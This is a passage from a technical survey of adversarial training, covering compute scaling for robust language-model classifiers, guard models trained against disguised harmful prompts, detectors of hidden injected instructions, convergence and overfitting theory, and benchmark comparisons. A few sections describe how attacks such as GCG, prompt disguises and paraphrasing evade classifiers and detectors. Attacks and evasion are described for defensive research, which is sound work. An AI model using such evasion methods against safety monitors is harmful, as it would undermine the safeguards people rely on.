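Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but each round takes more compute, and the total is higher. Canale (2026) estimated this increase in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* by reanalysing Howe's published data under a preregistered plan. Across eight Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion weights, the compute needed to bring the attack success rate on spam down to 10% and keep it there grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the compute, but only about 40% as many training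 examples.

All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. The compute for the defence falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents were even lower for film reviews (0.35) and a password-checking task (0.40).

The exponent may be too low because the training recipe changes with model size. Small models train for more rounds against attacks that strengthen more slowly, which probably inflates their compute. Among the four smallest models, which share a recipe, the estimate was 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the exponent is too low.

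### Defender's compute against attacker's compute

The attacker can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed against 2% of texts, and how that amount grows with the compute used for adversarial training. When they plotted one against the other on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.7, for example, doubling the training compute would multiply the compute the attacker needs by only 1.6, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would have more than they needed for the same success rate. The slope was lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

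Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, a large enough model will take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from one kind of defence and a few attacks. Also, the defender trains once for all inputs, whereas the attacker needs compute for each text.

### Which attacks the training covers

Training on GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text token by token. Training on a weak attack worked much less well. When Howe and colleagues trained some models on random tokens, chosen without any gradient, GCG's success rate against small models fell only from above 95% to just below 75%, and large models gained less. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained this way reached the 10% target, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

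Robustness also depended on where the attacker inserted tokens. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model reliably stayed robust. The classifiers had probably learned in part to discount odd text near the end, which is easier than learning to ignore it anywhere.

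*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that a BERT spam filter trained on only some kinds of altered message came within 2.3 percentage points of a fully trained one on unseen attacks of the same family.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that give each text a score, for instance for its relevance to a search query. An attack succeeds if it makes a bad text outscore a good one. They found that training on one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. They then combined one-step perturbations of the word vectors with token swaps, simple typing errors or inserted sentences, choosing among these three at random for each text to save compute. The combination could give more robustness than training on a single attack, even against that same attack, and it also improved performance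 on clean text.

### Fresh attacks or stored ones

The best evidence on stored attacks comes from a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained one against an attacker that rewrites harmful requests in disguise while keeping their intent. The attacker draws on a growing collection of strategies and learns from its failures against the current guard. Qi and colleagues compared this with simpler versions given the same budget and number of samples:

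| Training attacks | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Made once, in advance, with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| Made during training, with a fixed set of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Made during training, with a fixed set of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing set of strategies, no feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| Growing set of strategies, with feedback | 95.0% |

With the same 200 strategies, generating the attacks during training added 2.9 points, and letting the attacker adapt added another 2.5. The gap was wider for kinds of attack not used in training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 26% as the collection grew from 50 to 200 strategies, compared with 49% for a guard trained on a fixed 50.

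A guard can also catch more harmful prompts by blocking nearly everything. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues disguised harmless prompts in the same way and trained on those too. The guard let through 80% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A version trained without the disguised harmless prompts let through 59%, and a version trained without any harmless prompts let through 25%. Both of these versions caught more harmful prompts, so measuring only harmful prompts would have made them look better than the full version.

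*DataSentinel* (2025) trains a related classifier to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data a language model reads. It treats training as a min-max problem against an attacker that adapts to the detector. The detector worked well against existing and adaptive attacks, provided the hidden text contained an instruction.

### How strong the training attack should be

Attackers try to evade detectors of machine-written text by paraphrasing it. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) sets the strength of the training attack by limiting how many times it may query the detector. Raising this limit from the lowest to the highest setting cut the success rate of paraphrasing attacks from 10.80% to 3.45%, but the extra queries take time and money.

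Training on stronger attacks does not always help. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that a detector trained on text paraphrased once still performed well on text paraphrased twice, and that training on twice-paraphrased text brought little further improvement.

Adversarial training can also help when labelled data are scarce. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) updates an attacker and a detector together. In its 32-shot setting, the detector reached 99.46% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 86.08% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. With 64 shots, the gap was only 0.4 points.

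The attacks used for testing also need enough compute. Tamber and colleagues ran theirs for up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, because smaller budgets made their models look more robust than they were.

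## When the two loops converge and when they do not

Adversarial training can fail in three ways. It may never converge, because every weight update changes the best attack. It may converge to a classifier that withstands only the attack used in training. Or it may produce a classifier that is robust on the training images but much less robust on new ones.

### A game that never settles

Suppose a classifier has one weight x, the attacker controls one number y, and the loss is xy. The classifier lowers the loss by gradient descent on x, and the attacker raises it by gradient ascent on y. Both gradients are zero at (0, 0), which is the solution.

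If both update at the same time with a step of 0.1, the new values are x − 0.1y and y + 0.1x. The squared distance from the solution is then

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

The distance therefore grows at every step, and the pair spirals outwards. It circles the solution once in about 63 steps, during which the squared distance grows by 87%.

If they update in turn, with the attacker using the new x, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays exactly constant, so the pair moves around a fixed ellipse. It no longer diverges, but it doesn't converge to the solution either.

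Razaviyayn and colleagues use this game to show that gradient descent and ascent can fail even on a very simple problem. Jiang and colleagues use it to explain why training against inexact attacks may cycle. They start at (1, 0) with a step of 0.0001 and draw the path as a circle. Their update rule produces an outward spiral, but each lap takes about 63,000 steps and adds only 0.06% to the squared distance from the origin.

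Universal adversarial training (UAT) has the same two forms. The version that updates the classifier and the perturbation simultaneously needs less computation, but it produced less robust classifiers than the version that updates them in turn. We would expect the same order from the game, but the game is only an illustration. Clipping stops a real perturbation from spiralling outwards indefinitely, and the UAT experiments measured accuracy, not cycling. Free adversarial training also updates both simultaneously, yet it matched PGD training.

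Solving the inner problem fully before each weight update removes the cycle. If y must lie between −1 and 1, the best attack is y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative, so the worst-case loss is |x|. Each weight update moves x towards zero by 0.1 until x is within 0.1 of zero. After that, x jumps back and forth across zero unless the step size shrinks.

A penalty on the attack also removes the cycle. If the loss is xy − y²/2, the best attack is y = x and the worst-case loss is x²/2, which has no kink at zero. Simultaneous updates with a step size of 0.1 spiral inwards, and the distance from the origin shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average.

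In some problems, a method that updates the classifier and the attacker each by its own gradient would not stay at the best classifier. Razaviyayn and colleagues give the example of the loss 0.2xy − cos y, where the classifier chooses x between −1 and 1 and the attacker chooses y between −2π and 2π. The worst-case loss is lowest at x = 0, where the attacker can choose y = π or y = −π. Against y = π, the classifier can lower its loss by moving x below zero, but the attacker then does better at y = −π.

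### Convergence for very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training reaches a low training loss if the network is wide enough. Their main theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks. After each gradient step, the method projects the weights back into a small ball around their random starting values. With high probability,

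min over t ≤ T of L_A(θₜ) ≤ min over θ in the ball of L*(θ) + τ

Here L_A is the average training loss under the inner loop's attack, L* is the loss under the strongest possible attack, T is the number of steps, and τ is the error the user will accept. The guarantee applies to the best step of the run, which may not be the last.

The proof relies on a very wide network being almost linear in its weights near its random initialisation. It treats the attack as setting a new loss function at every step, so the attack can follow any rule, even one whose output jumps when the weights change slightly.

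For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues removed the projection. They also showed that the training loss can get arbitrarily close to zero if a robust classifier exists among the functions that very wide networks can approximate. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) extends the analysis to ReLU networks without the projection.

The required width is far greater than that of practical networks. It grows at least as fast as H¹⁶/τ⁷, where H is the number of layers and τ is the error. Halving the error multiplies this expression by 128, and doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 65,536. The weights of a practical network are also not constrained to stay close to their starting values.

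The guarantee also covers only the attack used in training. It holds even for an attack that leaves every image unchanged, where it describes clean training. The theorem does not rule out catastrophic overfitting, after which a network has low loss under FGSM but almost no accuracy under PGD. Gao and colleagues list protection against other attacks as an open question.

Their result on capacity is closer to what experiments show. Suppose a class of functions can fit any labels on n well-separated points and keep each label constant in a ball around its point. Its VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, must then grow at least in proportion to n times the number of input values. Some networks can fit the labels at the points alone with a VC dimension of about n log n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the difference can be large. This supports Mądry's finding that robust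 training needs wider networks.

### How well must the inner loop do?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure of how close an attack is to a local maximum. They call it the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

FOSC(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked image and g is the gradient of the loss at x′. FOSC is how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set if it were linear with gradient g. It is zero when g is zero, or when every pixel is at the limit that its gradient points towards.

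For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and the input (0.5, 0.2), FOSC is 0.093 at the clean input. Successive PGD steps of 0.04 lower it to 0.061, 0.022 and then zero. But a FOSC of zero does not mean the attack is the worst-case one. On the one-coordinate network where FGSM fails, the failed attack at δ = −0.1 also has a FOSC of zero, because the coordinate is at its limit and the local gradient points outwards.

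Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and found that attacks with lower FOSC were stronger. FOSC also tracked the final robustness of differently trained networks better than the loss did. PGD reached low FOSC easily early in training and less easily later. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs made the final network more robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that very strong attacks early in training may push the network towards overly complex features.

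Their method, dynamic training, therefore strengthens the attack over time. It sets a FOSC threshold that falls steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs, and it stops PGD on each image once FOSC drops below the threshold. They compared it with PGD training and with a curriculum that increases the number of PGD steps during training:

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW |
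|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Small | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Small | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide ResNet | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide ResNet | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On the small network, dynamic training improves both clean accuracy and robustness. On the wide ResNet, it improves robustness by 2.9 points against PGD but only half a point against CW, and it lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points. The PGD baseline for the wide ResNet is Mądry's, and none of these tests used AutoAttack. The strategy network in LAS-AT also moved from mixed to strong attacks, although nobody prescribed that order, which gives the advice some independent support.

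Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem. It assumes that the loss has smoothly varying gradients, that the noise from sampling batches is limited, and that the loss is strongly concave in the attack. Strong concavity means that the loss curves downwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount μ. If every attack has a FOSC of at most ν, then the squared gradient of the worst-case loss, averaged over T training steps, is at most

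C/√T + 2K²ν/μ

C depends on the noise and the starting point, and K limits how fast the weight gradient changes as the input changes. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term. The second term shrinks only with better attacks, not with more training. A small gradient means training has nearly settled, but the classifier may still not be robust.

Strong concavity is the least realistic assumption. It fails even for a linear classifier, the simplest case, because the logistic loss is convex in the input. A strongly concave function also has only one maximum in the allowed set, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima around single images.

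### Making the inner problem concave

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi obtain strong concavity by changing the attack. Instead of a hard limit, they charge the attacker for distance:

max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖²

If the gradient of the loss changes smoothly with the input and the penalty weight γ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The inner problem then has one maximum, and gradient ascent finds it quickly. In the xy game, the term −y²/2 likewise gives the inner problem a single maximum.

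The resulting theorem has the same form as Wang's, with one term that falls as 1/√T and another that depends on how accurately the inner loop solves its problem. Training took five to ten times as long as clean training.

The convergence theorem of Sinha and colleagues requires a large penalty on the distance an attack moves the input. This penalty keeps the attacks small, so they guarantee only small to moderate robustness. The theorem also requires smooth activations, which rules out ReLUs. It does not apply to ordinary PGD training at ε = 8/255, which does not penalise distance within that limit.

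Razaviyayn and colleagues describe another route, which replaces the whole allowed set with a short list of attacks. For each image, the method runs K attacks and trains on the one with the highest loss. Choosing the maximum of K losses is equivalent to choosing weights p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1 and maximise

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_KL_K

This expression is linear in the weights p, so the inner problem is concave but not strongly concave. On MNIST, the method reached 95.17% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 91.41% for PGD adversarial training and 94.36% for another rival. At ε = 0.4, the accuracies were 94.22%, 78.67% and 94.11% respectively. The other rival therefore achieves most of the same gain over PGD training at the larger limit. The convergence guarantee covers only the attacks on the list, so it does not extend to harmful changes that none of them finds.

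### Robust overfitting

Even when training settles and the training attack is strong, robustness may not carry over to new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter trained networks with PGD far beyond the point of best test performance. The robust training loss kept falling, but robust accuracy on test images fell as well:

| Data | Limit ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
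|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting differs from the usual behaviour of clean training, in which test accuracy keeps improving or stays level. It also differs from catastrophic overfitting, which is sudden and makes the training attack fail.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to decline shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Smoother schedules did not prevent the decline, and they gave a lower peak. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy at their peak and at the end of training, but it still fell between the two. The robust accuracy of TRADES also fell, from 55.9% to 49.4%, in a rerun by Rice and colleagues.

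Early stopping removes most of the loss. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the best checkpoint. They compared this with other remedies on a ResNet-18, again under PGD. "Best" is the highest test accuracy at any point in the run:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
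| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra data | 59.8% | 52.9% |

For early stopping, the second figure is the accuracy of the checkpoint selected using the held-out images. It is within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint's accuracy, so 1,000 images were enough to find a good stopping point.

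Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy then varied widely from epoch to epoch, so they still needed early stopping for it to reach 59.8%.

Early stopping also changes how other methods compare. With the network and 20-step test that Zhang and colleagues used for TRADES, PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Dynamic training's gain of 2.9 points on a wide ResNet is much smaller than the gain from stopping at the right time.

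This comparison does not include weight averaging, which delayed some catastrophic collapses. Averaging might smooth out the swings that Rice and colleagues saw with extra data, but it would help less against a steady decline, because the average eventually follows the weights.

Robust overfitting is avoidable in theory. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that some very large networks fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still classify attacked test data well. The proof requires good data, well-separated classes and a suitable limit on the attack. It constructs these networks directly, so it does not show that gradient descent finds them. The paper also concludes that some gap between robust performance on training and test data is inevitable.

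### Algorithmic stability

Bounding how much the trained model depends on any single training example also bounds that gap. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most β. The expected gap between training and test loss is then at most β.

For example, suppose an algorithm receives n numbers between 0 and 1 and predicts their mean. Replacing one number moves the mean by at most 1/n. If the loss is the distance between the prediction and a new number, the loss also changes by at most 1/n, so the gap shrinks as n grows.

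For gradient descent, the usual proof compares two runs that start from the same weights and see the same examples in the same order, except for one replaced example. Let D be the distance between their weights. If the loss is smooth, the distance after a step on a shared example is at most (1 + ηκ)D, where η is the learning rate and κ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights. Since D starts at zero, it stays zero until the runs reach the replaced example.

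The adversarial loss is not smooth, even when the clean loss is, because a tiny change in the weights can move the best attack to a distant point. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) credits the proof of non-smoothness to Xing and colleagues (2021) and Xiao and colleagues (2022), and notes that the TRADES loss is not smooth either. In the xy game with y between −1 and 1, for example, the worst-case loss is |x|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0.

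This jump can drive two similar runs apart. Suppose one run is at x = 0.01 and the other is at x = −0.01, and both take a step with a learning rate of 0.1. They land on −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. With the smooth loss x²/2, the distance would shrink to 0.018.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) therefore works with a weaker property called approximate smoothness, which adds a constant c to the limit on how much the gradient can change. The distance after a step on a shared example is then at most

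(1 + ηκ)D + ηc

*PRBench* (2025) gives a similar lemma. Replacing one example affects only a small share of the steps, and that share shrinks as the data set grows. But the term ηc can enter at every step, so adding data does not remove it from the bound. This term grows with ε because the best attack can move further within a larger allowed set when the weights change.

The 2022 analysis also covers losses that are strongly concave in the attack. The adversarial loss is then smooth, so the standard stability bounds apply. But real losses are not strongly concave, and such bounds explain little of the poor robustness on test data.

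### Updating both sides at once

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) applies stability analysis to min-max training. Its bounds suggest that a model generalises better when both sides update simultaneously with similar learning rates. Simultaneous and non-simultaneous methods have similar bounds on convex-concave problems, but experiments on harder problems favoured simultaneous updates.

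These bounds are compatible with the divergence of simultaneous updates in the xy game. The bounds concern the gap between training and test performance, while the game concerns whether training reaches a solution. A method that performs badly on both training and test data can still have a small gap.

Free adversarial training, which updates the attack and the weights at the same time, is a natural test. It produced classifiers about as robust as those from seven-step PGD training, but test accuracy alone cannot show which method has the smaller gap. The condition of similar learning rates is also hard to apply when the attack moves by sign steps of size ε and the weights move along raw gradients.

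### Bounds for bilevel and min-max methods

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measure stability by the change in the learned parameters instead of the loss. They replace one validation example at a time and average the resulting change. If that average is at most β and the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the parameters, the generalisation gap is at most Lβ. Their analysis lets the inner variable carry over from one outer step to the next, as the shared perturbation does in UAT, whereas PGD training restarts its attack at every step.

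Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization*, extend this to minimisation problems that contain an inner min-max problem. Adversarial training would fit this form if the inner problem trained the classifier against attacks and the outer problem used validation data to tune a setting, such as the weight 1/λ in TRADES.

When all variables update once per step, the bound on the gap grows no faster than T/m for small enough step sizes, where T is the number of steps and m the number of validation examples. If the outer loss is also convex, about √m steps are enough to bring the model's loss to within the order of 1/√m of the best possible loss. For 50,000 examples that is about 224 steps, whereas 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 take about 78,000 steps.

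With K inner steps for each of T outer steps, the bound becomes

√3ᵀ · T^(a+1) · K^((b+1)T+1) / m

up to a constant factor, where a and b are positive constants below 1. Their experiments used 2,000 validation examples, 50 outer steps and 300 inner steps by default. Leaving aside the constant factor, the formula gives more than 10¹³⁶ for those settings. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 1, so the bound carries no information.

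### Do the bounds predict anything measured?

The bounds agree in direction with some experiments. They generally grow with the number of steps and shrink with more data, and Rice and colleagues found that early stopping and extra data both help. But most theories of overfitting would also predict these effects.

The timing fits less well. The extra term for adversarial training is proportional to the learning rate, so it accumulates fastest before the learning rate is cut. But on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images began to fall only after the cut.

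Zhang and Yuan's experiments cannot settle the matter for classifiers because they did not attack one. They trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other scores them, on frames from Charlie Chaplin films. The gap changed with the number of steps, the step size and the amount of validation data roughly as the theory suggests, but they did not compare its size with the value of the bound.

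For now, a held-out set is a better guide to when to stop training than these bounds. None of them gives a stopping point for a CIFAR-10 network, while choosing one with 1,000 held-out images lost only 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

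## The methods compared on robustness, accuracy and cost

Robust accuracies measured under different threat models should not be ranked together, because the ranking would mostly reflect the difficulty of the attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with UAT had 91.8% accuracy under a universal attack and 17.21% under per-input PGD, both at 8/255. MAT's 53% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was measured against patch attacks.

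For the reason Mummadi and colleagues gave, a network's true accuracy under universal attack is at least its true accuracy under per-input attack at the same ε. No similar bound relates either accuracy to accuracy under patch attack. A patch can change a few pixels by far more than ε, while an ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel by at most ε, so neither set of changes contains the other.

Averaging over threat models does not solve the problem. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but accuracy against the worst attack for each model was below random guessing.

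### The cost of one weight update

In the table, a pass means one forward and one backward pass through the classifier for a batch, and K is the number of attack steps.

| Training | Passes per weight update | Kept between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | Nothing |
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | Nothing |
| Free | 1, with m updates on each batch | The last perturbation |
| PGD | K + 1 | Nothing |
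| BETA, with C classes | K(C − 1) + 1 | Nothing |
| UAT | 2 | One perturbation |
| UAT, low-cost | 1 | One perturbation |
| MAT | K + 1, plus F forward passes | A pool of patches |

These counts overstate the work in an attack step. In a training step, the backward pass computes gradients for each layer's inputs and for its weights, and each set takes about as much work as the forward pass. An attack step can skip the weight gradients, so if a forward pass takes one unit of work, an attack step takes two and a training step takes three. Ten-step PGD training then takes 23 units, about 7.7 times the work of clean training instead of 11 times.

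This rough count agrees with the estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary update. With their TRADES loss, the attack takes 20 units and training on the clean and attacked images takes six, equivalent to 8.7 ordinary updates in total.

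Running times differ less between methods than the number of passes per update does, probably because some work, such as loading data, is the same for every method. MAT with K = 5 needs at least six passes per update, but took only a little over four times as long as clean training on Tiny ImageNet.

### Fast methods under one protocol

*FastAT Benchmark* (April 2026) is the most controlled comparison of fast methods against PGD training. Pan and Yao reimplemented every method in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny ImageNet, all at ε = 8/255 and without extra training data. For each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

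Two of the methods compared below have not been described yet. LIET is a single-step method that removes label information to prevent catastrophic overfitting. NuAT penalises the difference between the classifier's outputs on clean and attacked images, treating the differences across a batch as a single matrix.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
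|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 |
| FGSM-UAP | 80.61% | 49.44% | 25.84% | 18.90% | 2,552 |
| FGSM-PCO | 84.69% | 48.52% | 19.97% | 11.24% | 2,997 |
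| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 1,979 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 |

The written protocol applies weight averaging to every method, but the tables list PGD training both with and without it. The single-step scores therefore presumably include averaging, and the fair comparison is with PGD training that also uses it. In that comparison, LIET comes within half a point of PGD training on both CIFAR datasets and takes 33% to 37% as long. Its 0.11-point lead on Tiny ImageNet is no larger than the variation between runs.

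Weight averaging adds 6.2 points of robust accuracy to PGD training on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny ImageNet. It increases training time by about 1% on CIFAR-10 and lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points across the three datasets. Few changes to the attack improve robust accuracy as much. Of the 19 other methods in the benchmark, 15 scored at least as high on CIFAR-10 as PGD training without averaging, and the best eight lie within 1.5 points of each other. The gain from averaging is in addition to the gain from choosing the best checkpoint, so averaging does more than replace early stopping.

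As with GAIRAT and LAS-AT, the ranking depends on the test attack. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET scores 56.12% and PGD training with averaging scores 54.28%, but LIET scores lower than PGD training with averaging under AutoAttack. SSAT, another single-step method, falls from 51.70% under PGD to 38.33% under AutoAttack.

### Stability, tuning and memory

An average over three seeds can hide a run in which robustness collapsed. The single-step method ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give roughly that mean and deviation. FGSM-RS had a standard deviation of 5.33 points.

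A small spread does not prove that a method is stable. Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% with a standard deviation of only 0.30, but when Pan retrained it under the same protocol, robustness collapsed in all three runs. Keeping the best checkpoint means that the network evaluated is from before the collapse, so a method can get a respectable score even if every run eventually collapses.

Some methods do well only on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PCO, which its designers describe as bilevel, has one of the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it scores 11.24%, 8.5 points below PGD training with averaging. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and Wang and colleagues had expected FGSM-PCO's mixing rule to work less well with many classes.

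NuAT's decline may be partly due to tuning. Pan's base method, which uses a similar batch-wide penalty, scored only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with the penalty weight that worked on CIFAR-10. With a weight about a third as large and a stronger penalty on differences between individual images, it scored 27.15%, slightly above PGD training with averaging. It reached 20.47% on Tiny ImageNet, also with weights chosen for that data set. Fixed settings prevent unequal tuning but penalise methods whose settings do not carry over between data sets. Pan's score benefited from tuning that the benchmark's methods did not get in that comparison.

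A method can also be impractical because it uses too much memory. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI, which stores a starting point for every training image, needed 18.57 GB of graphics memory, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET and 4.56 GB for PGD training with averaging. GradAlign needed 6.76 GB but took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD training.

The benchmark covers only one perturbation limit, and single-step methods fall further behind at larger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports AutoAttack results at four limits on CIFAR-10. PGD training scored 2.5 points higher than N-FGSM at the smallest limit and 4.7 points higher at the largest, where PGD training scored only 11.48%. On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM scored 0.00% at the largest limit and PGD training scored 4.13%.

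Pan and Yao also helped design LIET and FGSM-UAP, two of the stronger methods in their comparison. Their code, configurations and results are public, so others can check them.

### Model size and synthetic data

The strongest models are far more robust than anything in the FastAT tables. *VanillaBench* reports in its results section that, in July 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A figure caption in the same paper gives a maximum of 64%, which its results contradict. The newest leaderboard entry was from 2024.

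Little of this progress came from a better inner loop. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a wide ResNet that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. They used ten-step PGD with a step size of 2/255, the TRADES loss and weight averaging, all familiar by then. The main changes were a much larger network and hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The top model has the same architecture and uses MeanSparse, which modifies a network's internal features after training.

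In late 2020, the best model on RobustBench without extra training data had 57.14% robust accuracy, while a model with the same architecture and extra data had 65.87%. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) used images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into images step by step, and mixed them one to one with real images. This doubled training time, regardless of the number of synthetic images. Under the ℓ2 threat model, it raised a wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 77.8%.

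Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the benefit grows with scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but E remains. The quality of the synthetic images affects both B and E, so poor images raise the minimum loss. With good images, it is best to use extra computation to increase N and D at about the same rate. With the worst images tested, more of the extra computation should go into the network.

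By this measure, the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and scored 70.69%, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%. Another network, trained entirely on synthetic images, scored 71.7%, so beating the old record did not require real images.

The fitted formula predicts that scaling alone will not solve the problem, because robust accuracy levels off near 90%. It also predicts that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times more than the 10²¹ or so used to train the study's best model. An extrapolation that large is very uncertain, but it does show how slowly robust accuracy improves with more computation.

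Some of the remaining error comes from invalid test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their model, and judged 727 of them invalid because the image no longer clearly showed its labelled class. Some looked like an object of another class. Without those 727 images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. So attacks on a robust network can break the assumption that the true label stays the same, even at 8/255.

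Estimated human accuracy on the full attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The estimate comes from only three people, all members of the research team, and assumes that people would get every image right that the model got right. The match is therefore suggestive but does not confirm the limit.

### Does synthetic data flatter the scores?

*FastAT Benchmark* cites a 2025 paper in which Pan, Yao and two colleagues examine whether synthetic training images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores. The concern is that hundreds of millions of generated images make training and test data less distinct. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training images would not leak the test images directly, but it could produce so many images similar to the test images that robustness on the test set becomes a poorer guide to robustness on photographs from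 elsewhere.

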